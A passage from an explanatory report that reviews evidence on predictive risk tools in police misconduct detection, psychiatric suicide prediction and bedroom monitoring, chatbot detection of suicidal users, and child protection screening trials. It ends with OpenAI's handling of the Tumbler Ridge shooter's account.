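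Machine learning can make the alerts more accurate. In 2016, Samuel Carton and colleagues built a model for the police in Charlotte, North Carolina. It correctly identified about 12% more of the officers who later had a serious incident than the department's own system did, with about 32% fewer false positives. A later study of Chicago by Greg Stoddard, Dylan Fitzpatrick and Jens Ludwig found that misconduct is partly predictable. It also found that counting an officer's past complaints, though less accurate than machine learning, could be good enough to make prevention worthwhile, so Chicago didn't need AI to find many of its high-risk officers. Both studies tested predictions, and neither showed that supervisors who received better alerts prevented more misconduct.

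The Met has recently tried something more ambitious, and it had good reason to. Louise Casey's independent review in 2023 found a broken misconduct system and failing vetting, according to the London Assembly's *Oversight of Met police culture* (2026). A BBC documentary later broadcast allegations of excessive force and of racist and misogynistic remarks at Charing Cross police station, after which the force dismissed ten serving or former officers.

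In a pilot with the American technology company Palantir, the Met combined data it already held about its staff. The software looks for patterns such as persistent absence, unusual overtime and misuse of police systems. Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct* (2026) adds that the software considers changes in officers' finances and whether they have opened files unrelated to their cases. The Police Federation, which represents officers, called this "automated suspicion" and warned that the software could misread the data, according to the OECD's *Metropolitan Police Use Palantir AI to Flag Officer Misconduct Raises Rights Concerns* (2026). For example, an officer's frequent absences may be due to illness rather than misconduct.

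In April 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced the results of a week of checks using the pilot and other technology. The force had arrested two officers and suspended two more in cases involving serious corruption or crime. Another 98 were being assessed for abusing the system that allocates shifts, and about 500 received prevention notices over the same problem. The force was also assessing 42 senior officers for breaking the rules on working from home. It had opened investigations into 12 officers over undeclared membership of the Freemasons and sent notices to 30 more.

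If nobody appears twice in those figures, they cover about 686 people, 87% of whom came to attention over shift records. If officers were claiming money they had not earned, that is real misconduct. But shift records don't capture the kind of behaviour the BBC filmed at Charing Cross, such as how an officer talks about women or treats a prisoner. The Met has not said how many flags were wrong, and some of the people assessed for misconduct may not have committed it.

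The checks did catch at least one person whom colleagues might have hesitated to accuse. Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe* reports that investigators found the head of the Met's volunteer officers had used his work phone to copy intimate pictures that a woman had sent him, which were set to disappear after one viewing. Apparently nobody had raised a concern about this before the checks. The force dismissed him after a fast-tracked hearing.

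Most flags will go into a disciplinary system that was already struggling. According to the London Assembly (2026), reports of wrongdoing from inside the Met rose from around 400 in 2021–22 to 1,400 in 2024–25, so colleagues were noticing more wrongdoing, or were more willing to report it, before the pilot began. The force responded by assigning 200 more officers to uncover and deal with misconduct, adding capacity that Chicago's gunshot programme lacked. But in June 2024 one specialist unit still had about 1,600 live cases. Police Professional's *Don't copy MPS on skipped hearings, forces told* (2026) summarises an inspection that in July 2026 graded the Met's vetting, professional standards and anti-corruption work as all requiring improvement.

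The inspectors also found that case outcomes depended heavily on who heard them. Misconduct meetings, which deal with less serious allegations, found 55% of cases not proven, while formal hearings found 13% not proven. The Met's own analysis in 2023 showed it was more likely to refer Black and ethnic minority staff to professional standards. By the time of the inspection, the force had completed only five of the 22 recommendations that followed. More accurate flags would not correct either problem, because both arise when people decide what to do about an allegation.

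Sometimes the Met lacked the legal power to act on what it knew. It did not need software to identify one officer, because it had itself given him four written warnings since 2015, including for sexual misconduct involving junior colleagues. The Met tried to remove officers like him by withdrawing their vetting clearance, until the High Court ruled in early 2025 that it had no legal power to do so. New regulations gave it that power in May 2025, and it dismissed him at the end of March 2026. Another 84 cases were under consideration.

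Other officers can still leave before anyone reaches a decision. Since May 2024 the Met has usually cancelled the hearing when an officer resigns during a gross misconduct investigation, because it has too many cases. An officer who avoids a hearing doesn't go on the public list of people barred from policing. Instead, the Met is supposed to leave a note on a national police database to warn any force that might hire them. Inspectors checked five of these cases and found that nobody had written the note in one.

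## Has AI detection improved mental health care?

Mental health services usually know more about the people they worry about than schools or police forces do. A psychiatric nurse may see a patient every day, and hospital records can go back decades. Yet patients still die by suicide during treatment, sometimes on wards where staff are supposed to check on them several times an hour. Services have tried software that ranks patients by risk and cameras in their bedrooms. Chatbot companies also detect signs of suicidal planning in people no clinician has met.

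### Predicting suicide from health records

For about fifty years, clinicians have used questionnaires to sort patients into high and low risk of suicide, with poor results. Machine learning can use far more information, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and past admissions. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of such models, covering 35 million records.

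A model's sensitivity is the share of people who later died by suicide that it had flagged, and its specificity is the share of everyone else that it left unflagged. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, the pooled sensitivity for suicide was 45% and the specificity was 95%. At the average suicide rate of 0.7% a year, 6% of the people flagged would die by suicide (the positive predictive value).

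At that rate, about 70 patients in a service of 10,000 would die by suicide within a year. A typical model would flag about 530 patients. About 32 of them would die by suicide, as would 38 patients the model rated as low risk. Models that predicted self-harm needing hospital treatment had almost the same sensitivity, but a larger share of their flags, 17%, were correct because self-harm is more common than suicide.

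Some published models look much better because of how researchers chose the test subjects. One Turkish study compared people who had attempted suicide with healthy volunteers. Nearly half the sample had made an attempt, and 84% of the model's flags were correct. If the same model worked equally well in a group where only 2% would make an attempt, about 11% of its flags would be correct.

A 6% chance of dying within a year is still almost nine times the average, so a score is informative. How a clinician can use it depends on the harm done if it is wrong. Detaining 530 people in hospital to protect 32 would be indefensible, but telephoning all 530 might be sensible. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which following up flagged patients was cost-effective if a model with 95% specificity had a sensitivity of at least 17%. The threshold for cognitive behavioural therapy was 36%, and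 the average model meets both.

Spittal and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models are too inaccurate to screen patients or decide who gets treatment. More than half of the people who die would miss out on treatment, and a low score might falsely reassure their clinicians. The researchers would rather hospitals assessed the needs of everyone who comes in after self-harm and offered them effective follow-up care. That is a good approach if a hospital has enough staff, but an understaffed one still has to choose whom to call first, and the review found machine learning no better at this than the old questionnaires. The evidence is also weak, since only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias.

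### REACH VET

The American health service for military veterans built a programme, REACH VET, around the cheaper kind of response. Every month, its model estimates each patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days and flags the 0.1% of patients at highest risk at each facility. That came to about 6,800 patients a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. A coordinator informs each patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient. The clinician might arrange more appointments or help write a safety plan, which sets out what the patient will do in a crisis.

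Each flag has a named responder, and the service records whether that person responds. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) describes how this worked as the programme became established.

| Share of flagged patients | March 2017 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% |
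| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% |
| Clinician re-evaluated the patient's care | 46% | 88% |
| Staff tried to contact the patient | 43% | 86% |
| Staff reached the patient | 32% | 61% |

At first, nobody contacted two thirds of the flagged patients, even though each had someone responsible for them. Improvement took almost two years, during which the service tracked every facility's progress monthly and gave technical help to those that struggled, according to *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population*.

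Measuring the effect on patients is difficult because the model flags people at an especially bad time, and many would improve anyway. To account for this, McCarthy and colleagues measured how flagged patients changed between the six months before the flag and the six months after it, then subtracted the change among patients who ranked just below the cut-off. They also applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, repeated the calculation, and subtracted that result. The analysis included 173,313 people.

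Among flagged patients, the share with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points, compared with 4 points among those just below the cut-off, a difference of 6. In the earlier period, the falls were 7 and 3 points, a difference of 4, so the programme's apparent effect is a fall of 2 points. Adjusting for age and sex increased the estimated fall to 5 points. That increase is odd because the average ages and the share of men barely differed between the two periods, so the smaller estimate seems safer.

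Over six months, for every 100 flagged patients, the programme was also associated with about 31 more completed appointments, eight fewer psychiatric admissions and three fewer days with an emergency department visit. The appointment figure is the most reliable, because the groups' trends in the other outcomes already differed slightly before the flag.

None of this produced a detectable fall in deaths. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) estimated that the suicide rate was 8% lower with the programme at 24 months, but the data were consistent with anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. At 12 months, the estimated rate was higher with the programme. The study would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

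Even a very successful programme of this kind could prevent only a small share of veterans' suicides. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction model* found that the model missed 98.1% of the patients who died by suicide, and that 0.05% of the patients it flagged died by suicide. On a list of 6,800 names, that is three or four deaths. If the phone calls prevented a quarter of those deaths, they would save about one life per monthly list.

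Clinicians probably already knew that most of the flagged veterans were seriously ill. The veterans' psychiatric admissions fell by an average of 0.77 per person after the flag, so they must have averaged at least that many in the six months before it. The flag gave a particular clinician a reason to look at the case again and call the patient, which suggests that the main shortage was of care.

### Cameras in the bedroom

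Staff on a psychiatric ward need to know what is happening now, which a score covering the next month doesn't show. Oxevision, made by Lio (formerly Oxehealth), is one of the bedroom sensor systems that measure pulse and breathing and alert staff to unusual activity. Staff can also view live video of the room. Half of England's mental health trusts have used Oxevision, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*.

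Cameras may avoid some weaknesses of ordinary checks on patients. *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients*, a study of a high-secure hospital, explains that staff usually look through the bedroom door every 15 to 30 minutes and can miss an incident or a decline in health between checks. Going in to measure a patient's pulse at night can also cause insomnia, which researchers have linked to agitation and suicidal behaviour. A camera could let staff check that a patient is breathing without waking them.

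Lio's head of patient safety, Laura Cozens, said in October 2025 that the system had supported staff in 1,774 incidents where patients might otherwise have come to serious harm. She said it had been critical in preventing serious incidents, including falls on a dementia ward, and had freed staff from paperwork. The Essex mental health trust told BBC News (*Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*) that it always used Oxevision alongside clinical assessment and with patients' consent. Preventing falls is a plausible benefit, because a confused patient who gets up at night may not call for help. But the 1,774 figure has the same weakness as the school companies' counts of lives saved.

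There is little independent evidence on whether AI detection has improved mental health care. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a systematic review, includes a project that surveyed 12 patients and six carers on a women's psychiatric intensive care ward in London, and a study that estimated costs from observational data at five trusts. In July 2026 the statisticians Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou reviewed the research for a public inquiry. Edwards, in *Mental health services in Essex*, quotes their conclusion that the research offers "only limited and cautious support" for such systems. The two statisticians found no strong independent evidence that the technology makes patients safer, and called for randomised research.

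Some patients object that the camera makes their illness worse. Sophie Alderman, 27, died by suicide in an Essex hospital in August 2022 while Oxevision was monitoring her room. Her illness had contributed to a fear of being spied on, and her mother, Tammy Smith, believes the camera deepened her paranoia. Patients in the high-secure hospital also described paranoia and anxiety, as Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in their reply to critics of their study, *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"*. Cozens answered "Possibly, yes" when asked whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy.

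NHS England's guidance asks trusts to justify monitoring technology for the individual patient and to seek consent, which rules out using it by default in every bedroom. A 2025 review of how the Essex trust obtained consent for Oxevision offered only "limited assurance", according to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). In March 2026 the health service ombudsman ordered the trust to compensate a patient for failings in how it had used the system in her care. After considering a pause, the trust decided to keep the cameras off unless a patient gives informed consent. This may make staff rely on the system less, because they can no longer assume that the camera in every room is on.

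### What the Lampard Inquiry has heard

The Lampard Inquiry is examining deaths among mental health inpatients in Essex between 2000 and 2023. Reports put the number at more than 2,000, but the inquiry still can't say with certainty how many people died. The inquiry's *Opening Statement of Counsel to the Inquiry* (2026) lists concerns about Oxevision, including that staff might be using it "covertly or informally" as a substitute for colleagues or for checks in person.

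Elise Sebastian, who was 16, died in April 2021 after staff found her unresponsive in her room. Nina Ali, a lawyer who represents 120 victims in the inquiry, says that staff had muted the alerts and left Elise alone for nearly 30 minutes. Ali says that in other cases staff ignored or misunderstood alerts. The inquiry has yet to rule on these allegations by the families. If they are true, the equipment produced alerts that staff did not act on, so a more sensitive camera would not have helped.

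Ordinary checks were unreliable too. Dawn Low, a reporter who worked undercover on four of the trust's wards in 2022, described agency staff sleeping when they should have been observing patients. She also doubted that staff had completed all the checks they recorded. The case for removing the cameras therefore depends partly on what would replace them, although staff who sleep during observations could also miss alerts.

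Louise Borton, a nurse who has managed wards in Essex, said Oxevision had "negatively impacted inpatient mental health care". Zoe Bunting said that when she joined an assessment unit, training was not immediately available and there was little guidance. Among other trusts, one in north-east England uses the system widely, while Leicestershire's tried it and chose not to extend it.

The statisticians thought Oxevision could probably save money by reducing one-to-one observation, in which a member of staff stays with a single patient. Temporary staff do much of this work, so reducing it would appeal to a trust that can't recruit enough nurses. Some patients may also prefer a camera to a stranger sitting in their room. But families fear that cameras will replace staff, and reducing one-to-one observation comes very close to that. The cameras could add to care if a trust moved the saved hours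 into therapy or faster responses, but if it hired fewer people instead, fewer staff would be available to answer the alerts.

Several witnesses complained of staff shortages. The psychiatrist Ian Davidson told the inquiry that a "culture of fear" had developed, in which staff expected criticism whatever they did, BBC News reported in *Inquiry told of 'culture of fear' in mental health*. The Essex wards seem to have lacked care more than knowledge, though the cameras may provide useful information about falls and physical illness at night.

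Baroness Lampard, who chairs the inquiry, held a further hearing in October 2026 to consider whether to make recommendations early on monitoring technology and resuscitation. She said she would make early recommendations if she found problems that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026). On 20 October, lawyers for bereaved families urged her to recommend suspending Oxevision on psychiatric wards across England (EconoTimes, *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*).

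### When someone tells a chatbot

People may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts that they have not shared with anyone else. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. Such conversations are hard to classify, and the estimate will include some mistakes.

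For most adults, the chatbot itself responds, and it is supposed to encourage them to seek help and give them a crisis line number. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy, although it may report users who threaten others. The next month it introduced alerts for parents who link their account to a teenager's. Staff review a possible crisis before the company contacts the parent.

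In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages so that teenagers who had not given their real age would also get the stricter protections. Later that year, it let adults nominate a trusted contact, whom the company can alert if its reviewers think the user is in serious danger. A California law that took effect in January requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referring them to crisis services.

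Like REACH VET's coordinator, the trusted contact is a specific person who receives the warning. But the contact is a friend or relative with no training and no power to arrange treatment, and the people most at risk may have nobody to nominate.

One lawsuit shows why a human response matters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. On either account, the company's software had detected that he was in danger, which his parents had not realised.

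### Who could take the referrals?

OpenAI would need 2,500 full-time employees to review all of these conversations, assuming five minutes for each of the 1.2 million users, or 100,000 hours a week. Any human response therefore has to start with software selecting a small fraction of the conversations, which carries the same risk of missing people as the hospital models.

Crisis lines are the easiest place to send people. The American 988 line received more than 16 million calls, texts and chats in its first three years, or about 100,000 a week. If one in eight of the users OpenAI detects lives in the United States, that would be 150,000 people. The line's workload would more than double if all of them contacted it, and would rise by about 15% if one in ten did. Extra funding could plausibly cover the smaller increase.

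Clinics and hospitals have less room. *Mental health crisis care* (2026), a report by HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, describes people in crisis waiting a long time in emergency departments for an assessment or a psychiatric bed. Bunting told the Lampard Inquiry that bed shortages often influenced decisions about whom to admit. A chatbot that persuaded more people to go to hospital would lengthen those queues, though some of those people would get help before a suicide attempt instead of after it.

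Police can reach a person's home at night, but they can't provide treatment, and an unexpected officer at the door can frighten someone already distressed. Some forces are also trying to do fewer welfare checks, as Lancashire's refusal to check on the future Southport attacker showed. If a chatbot company asked for thousands of checks a week, forces would have to take officers away from other emergencies or refuse many requests.

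## When has a risk score led to better decisions?

The strongest evidence that an algorithm can improve an overstretched public service comes from child protection in the United States. In two randomised trials, staff who saw a risk score when deciding how to respond to reports about children seem to have made better decisions. Other studies have found smaller effects or none.

### Which calls to investigate

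American child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year from teachers, doctors, police officers, neighbours and others who suspect that a child is being abused or neglected. They investigate about half. Staff often have only minutes to decide whether to investigate, using a short account from the caller and any records the agency has on the family. If they decide wrongly, they may leave a child in danger or put a family through an intrusive investigation for nothing.

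The calls show that somebody has already noticed a possible problem, but the agency may then assess it wrongly. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together*, calculated from Californian records that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that the agency did not investigate.

Staff may also have more records than they can use. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who could look up hundreds of data points about a family but found it hard to use them systematically. A score could help them more than extra information, which England's earlier child databases were meant to provide.

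### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning to go through new reports. They read out the caller's account, looked up the family's records and discussed the case until they agreed on whether to send an investigator. They sent one for about 30% of reports.

The researchers randomly assigned 4,681 children to two groups by household. For one group, a team member, usually the supervisor, could open a screen showing each child's score from 1 to 20, with the household's highest score displayed most prominently. For the other group, the screen showed no score. Families reported again stayed in their original group.

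The score estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. The chance was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at a score of 20. The model relied mostly on the household's past contact with child protection. It did not use race, ethnicity, disability or any information about the new allegation. Workers could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

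Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state to find out whether children were safer. An agency's own figures would have been a poor test, because the agency can confirm abuse only in the families it investigates. They started counting hospital visits 30 days after the first report, since an investigation can itself lead to a medical examination.

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the score | With the score | p-value |
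|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | 47.4 | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | 13.2 | 0.07 |
| Emergency visits that good care might have prevented | 13.7 | 12.1 | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol use or exposure | 7.9 | 4.5 | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.59 |

Injury admissions fell by 21%, though the data are consistent with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. All six measures moved in the right direction, but none of the changes was statistically significant on its own at the 0.05 level. An index combining the six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). This fall is about a ninth of the difference in the index between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. The researchers registered the six measures in advance, but not the index, and a simple count of the visits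 gave a p-value of 0.10.

The clearest improvement was among the children who came to the most harm. The share of children in the worst 1% on the index was 1.5% without the score and 0.6% with it, a difference of about 20 children. Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison either, but an outage supports their conclusion. The tool was unavailable for 11% of the children who should have had a score, and those children fared about as well as the group without scores.

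The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, and about $15,000 a year to maintain after that.

### Using a score without obeying it

Teams with the score made better choices about which families to investigate. When investigators visited, they found an injured child in about 11% of cases with the score, compared with 6% without it. Among children who were not investigated, those assessed by teams with the score later came to less harm. These teams did not investigate more families, or become more likely to investigate children with high scores, although those children were in more danger on average.

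Teams' meeting notes suggest an explanation. Teams that had the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and the increase was similar for words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. A team may learn from a high score only that a family has been in trouble for years, which could lead them to ask whether this call describes anything new. The improvement was almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the team recorded uncertainty in its notes or talked for at least 15 minutes.

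It is also possible that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to consider the family's past. The researchers could not rule this out, because they did not test a screen with a meaningless score.

Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children would have fared no better than they did when workers used the score as they saw fit. The agency would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children. State law would not have allowed this rule. Workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no record, and they can't investigate a high-scoring child if the caller describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect.

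The 21% effect is surprisingly large for a tool that changed so little else, and the true effect may well be smaller. Suppose the score altered the decision for ten children in every 100, adding five to the list for investigation and removing five who came to no harm as a result. To produce that effect, the five extra investigations would have to prevent 3.4 injury admissions, or about 0.7 each, which is four times the average number per child in the trial. This is possible because harm was concentrated in a few children who went to hospital repeatedly. Children in the trial were also the subject of 2.2 reports on average, so the score could influence more than one decision about the same child.

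The results on race are encouraging but are based on only 170 Black children. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate if the child was Black. With the tool, the rates were similar. The smallest group in this comparison had 23 children. Black, Hispanic and low-income children and girls also seemed to have the largest health gains, but the differences were not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported these differences as significant because of an error in how a statistical command handled the data.

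### The Northampton trial

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) followed 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors had to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Supervisors always had the standard case records, and the researchers randomised whether they also received a risk score.

When supervisors saw the score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. Little changed for children at lower risk. The agency later received fewer new maltreatment reports about children whose case supervisors had seen the score. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

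These supervisors directed more help to high-scoring children, which the Colorado teams did not do. Both trials show that a score can help, but in different ways. One possible reason for the difference is that the supervisors were deciding how much attention a case needed, and a family's history may be a better guide to that than to whether a particular phone call describes abuse.

A fall in later reports is a weaker sign of safety than a fall in injuries. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour might report, so the extra placements could explain some of the fall in reports. Allegheny County's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that the county stopped using its model to predict repeat reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. In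 Colorado, hospital visits fell without a significant change in repeat reports. Foster care also separates children from their families, so more placements are an improvement only if those children were unsafe at home.

### The dispute over Allegheny's tool

Both trials followed a much more controversial project, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced it in August 2016. It was the first automated risk model to help child protection staff make decisions. Like the Colorado tool, it gives a score from 1 to 20, but it goes further by making investigation the default when the score is above 17 and the household includes a child aged 16 or under. A supervisor has to approve any decision not to investigate.

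The county receives about 15,000 referrals a year. Alex Jutca, who leads its analytics team, said in Statecraft's *How to Fix Risk Assessment in Child Welfare* that staff should sometimes disagree with the software. For example, a family with a clean record may still face a very serious allegation.

The tool reduced racial disparities in the county's child protection decisions, though critics had feared that a model trained on past decisions would repeat past discrimination. Over half of the county's referrals involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its residents are Black. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. Before it, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral about a Black child than one about a white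 child. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points and cut the gap in how often children were taken from home within three months by nearly half.

The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes in the county after 2016 could explain part of the result. Rittenhouse and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the referrals with others that the law requires the county to investigate regardless of score. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) disclosed in an earlier draft that two of them had built the tool under contract to the county. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but independent researchers should try to replicate them.

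A narrower racial gap is not necessarily an improvement. The campaign group NCCPR (2019), which thinks agencies take too many children from their parents, objected that the county was reducing disparities by "ensnaring more white children" instead of fewer children of colour. Consistent with that objection, Rittenhouse and colleagues found the effect mainly among high-scoring referrals, where the default is to investigate. But they also found fewer mistakes for both races, as staff investigated fewer children who then stayed at home and turned away fewer who were later removed. This answers the objection only for people who accept that the courts generally remove the right children.

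In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was looking into complaints that the tool could discriminate against disabled parents. The department that runs the tool also provides services for intellectual disability, and mental health treatment for people who are uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A parent who uses these services leaves records that a wealthier parent with a private therapist does not. If a model counts those records as signs of risk, parents may get higher scores for seeking help. The Colorado model left disability out, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because other records can reveal much the same thing.

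It is less clear whether the tool has made children in Allegheny safer. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) aimed to test whether the tool helped staff choose the right cases without overloading them. According to Grimon and Mills, the evaluation showed smaller racial disparities but less definite effects on children's welfare.

Concerns about race led Oregon to stop using a similar algorithm and were part of why California abandoned its plans for one. The federal government has since become more interested in these tools. The think tank FREOPP, which supports the technology, cites a 2026 federal brief on how risk models could improve child safety.

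### Where scores changed little

In another large county in the western United States, a software limitation meant that the case management system could display a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared the morning and afternoon meetings using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. When teams could see the score, they investigated slightly fewer low-risk children and gave more of the other low-risk children a less intrusive type of assessment. Nothing changed for children at higher risk, and the effects faded after the early months.

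This suggests that the Colorado results may not last, since that trial ran for only 17 months. But it does not directly contradict them, because the Colorado teams also treated high-scoring children no differently on average. They improved by choosing better among children with similar scores, and Haim and Vaithianathan could easily have missed such an improvement because they compared decisions at each level of risk.

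In a trial of a similar tool at another agency, Fitzpatrick and colleagues found slightly shorter discussions and some change in how often staff investigated. The trial was too weak to show whether children were safer. The pandemic disrupted it, and the researchers randomised by team and day, so a family could be in one group for its first report and the other for its next.

Broader comparisons have also had mixed results. Eiermann's *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (2024) used data on more than a million investigations. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, it found no clear reduction in later maltreatment. Racial gaps narrowed, but agencies may have intervened more often in poor families. Parker and colleagues studied several counties in one state and found that investigations of poorer families increased in some counties, while disparities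 fell in others.

In Britain, researchers have tested the models' predictions but not their effect on decisions. In 2020 the research centre What Works for Children's Social Care published results from four English local authorities, where it had tried to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a child's case would become more serious. None of the models reached the minimum accuracy the researchers had set. On average, they missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong.

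Those results are a good reason not to let a model decide which children get help, but a weaker reason not to use it for advice. Even in Colorado, about half of the children with the highest possible score, 20, did not go into foster care, so a worker who treated that score as proof of danger would often have been wrong. Nobody in the British tests gave social workers the predictions to see whether their decisions improved.

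### Why did the score help?

In both successful trials, the score went to people who already had to make a decision about the child, and it didn't create new reports for them to read. They could also act on their decision by sending an investigator or arranging services. By contrast, Chicago's gunshot sensors created extra calls for busy officers, and the city's list of people at risk gave commanders names but little guidance on what to do.

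The Colorado workers also knew that the software did not take the new allegation into account. Only they had heard it, so they could not leave the judgement to the score. That may have protected them from the social loafing seen in experiments where people check a machine that does the same task. They seem to have been right to trust their own knowledge. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite De-Arteaga's finding that workers in Allegheny were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made incorrect.

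We can only infer from two trials that these features explain the success. Allegheny's tool and the one shown only in morning meetings also went to staff who had to decide and could act, without adding to their reports, but the evidence that those tools protected children is weaker. These features may therefore help, or even be necessary, but they do not guarantee a good result.

Other explanations are possible. The Colorado teams made decisions together, and discussion may have corrected mistakes that one person relying on a score would have made. The same research group helped develop the tools in Colorado and Allegheny, and its experience in training staff may be hard to copy. Chance could also account for some of the Colorado effect, because the main results were close to the threshold for statistical significance.

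The most important rival explanation is that the danger was much more common. Callers had already picked out these children, and nearly half of those with the top score would go into foster care within two years. In the hospital studies of suicide, only about 6% of flagged patients would die by suicide in a year, and a far smaller share of worrying school essays lead to murder. So a score might not help a school or police force even if it went to the right person.

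Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving the same score to the team handling a case in some areas and to a separate monitoring unit in others. If children fared better only where the case team received the score, that would be much stronger evidence that it matters who receives it.

Even a successful child protection score would have been a poor fit for the Southport attacker, because these models predict whether a child will have to leave home, which usually means danger from the parents. Jutca's example of a high-scoring child whom his staff should not investigate was a teenager at risk of being put on juvenile probation. A summary of the attacker's history might still have made Lancashire's safeguarding hub hesitate before closing his case in March 2022.

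## Who must act when an AI company sees a danger?

The Colorado social workers who saw a risk score already had to decide what to do about the child, but an AI company that finds a threat in a conversation has no such job. It can close the user's account, but it cannot take away a gun or have someone assessed in hospital. In June 2025 OpenAI considered whether to tell the Canadian police about a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,700 people in northern British Columbia, and chose not to. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people.

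### What OpenAI and the police knew

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) wrote that software detected the account and that staff then reviewed it for breaches of the company's rules and for possible referral to the police. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning". AP reported that, at the time, OpenAI referred users to the police only if it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

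The Wall Street Journal revealed after the attack that staff had disagreed. Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* reports that the Journal's sources said the user had described gun violence scenarios over several days. In *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada’s AI Regulation Failure*, the health ethicist Bélisle-Pipon (2026) writes that roughly a dozen employees knew about the account. Some of them urged the company to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the force that covers the town. Van Rootselaar later opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name.

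The police had different information. Officers had visited the family home several times over several years because of concerns about her mental health, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). They had detained her more than once for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act. About two years before the attack, they had also seized guns from the home, but returned them after the lawful owner petitioned a court.

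On the day of the attack she shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and a teaching assistant at the secondary school, and finally herself. Another 25 people were wounded. The next day, OpenAI staff met a provincial official to discuss opening a Canadian office and did not mention the account, according to Global News. The staff at that meeting may not have known about it. A day later the company asked the province how to contact the RCMP, which suggests that it had no established way to reach the force, even though it had earlier considered calling it.

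### What the lawsuits allege

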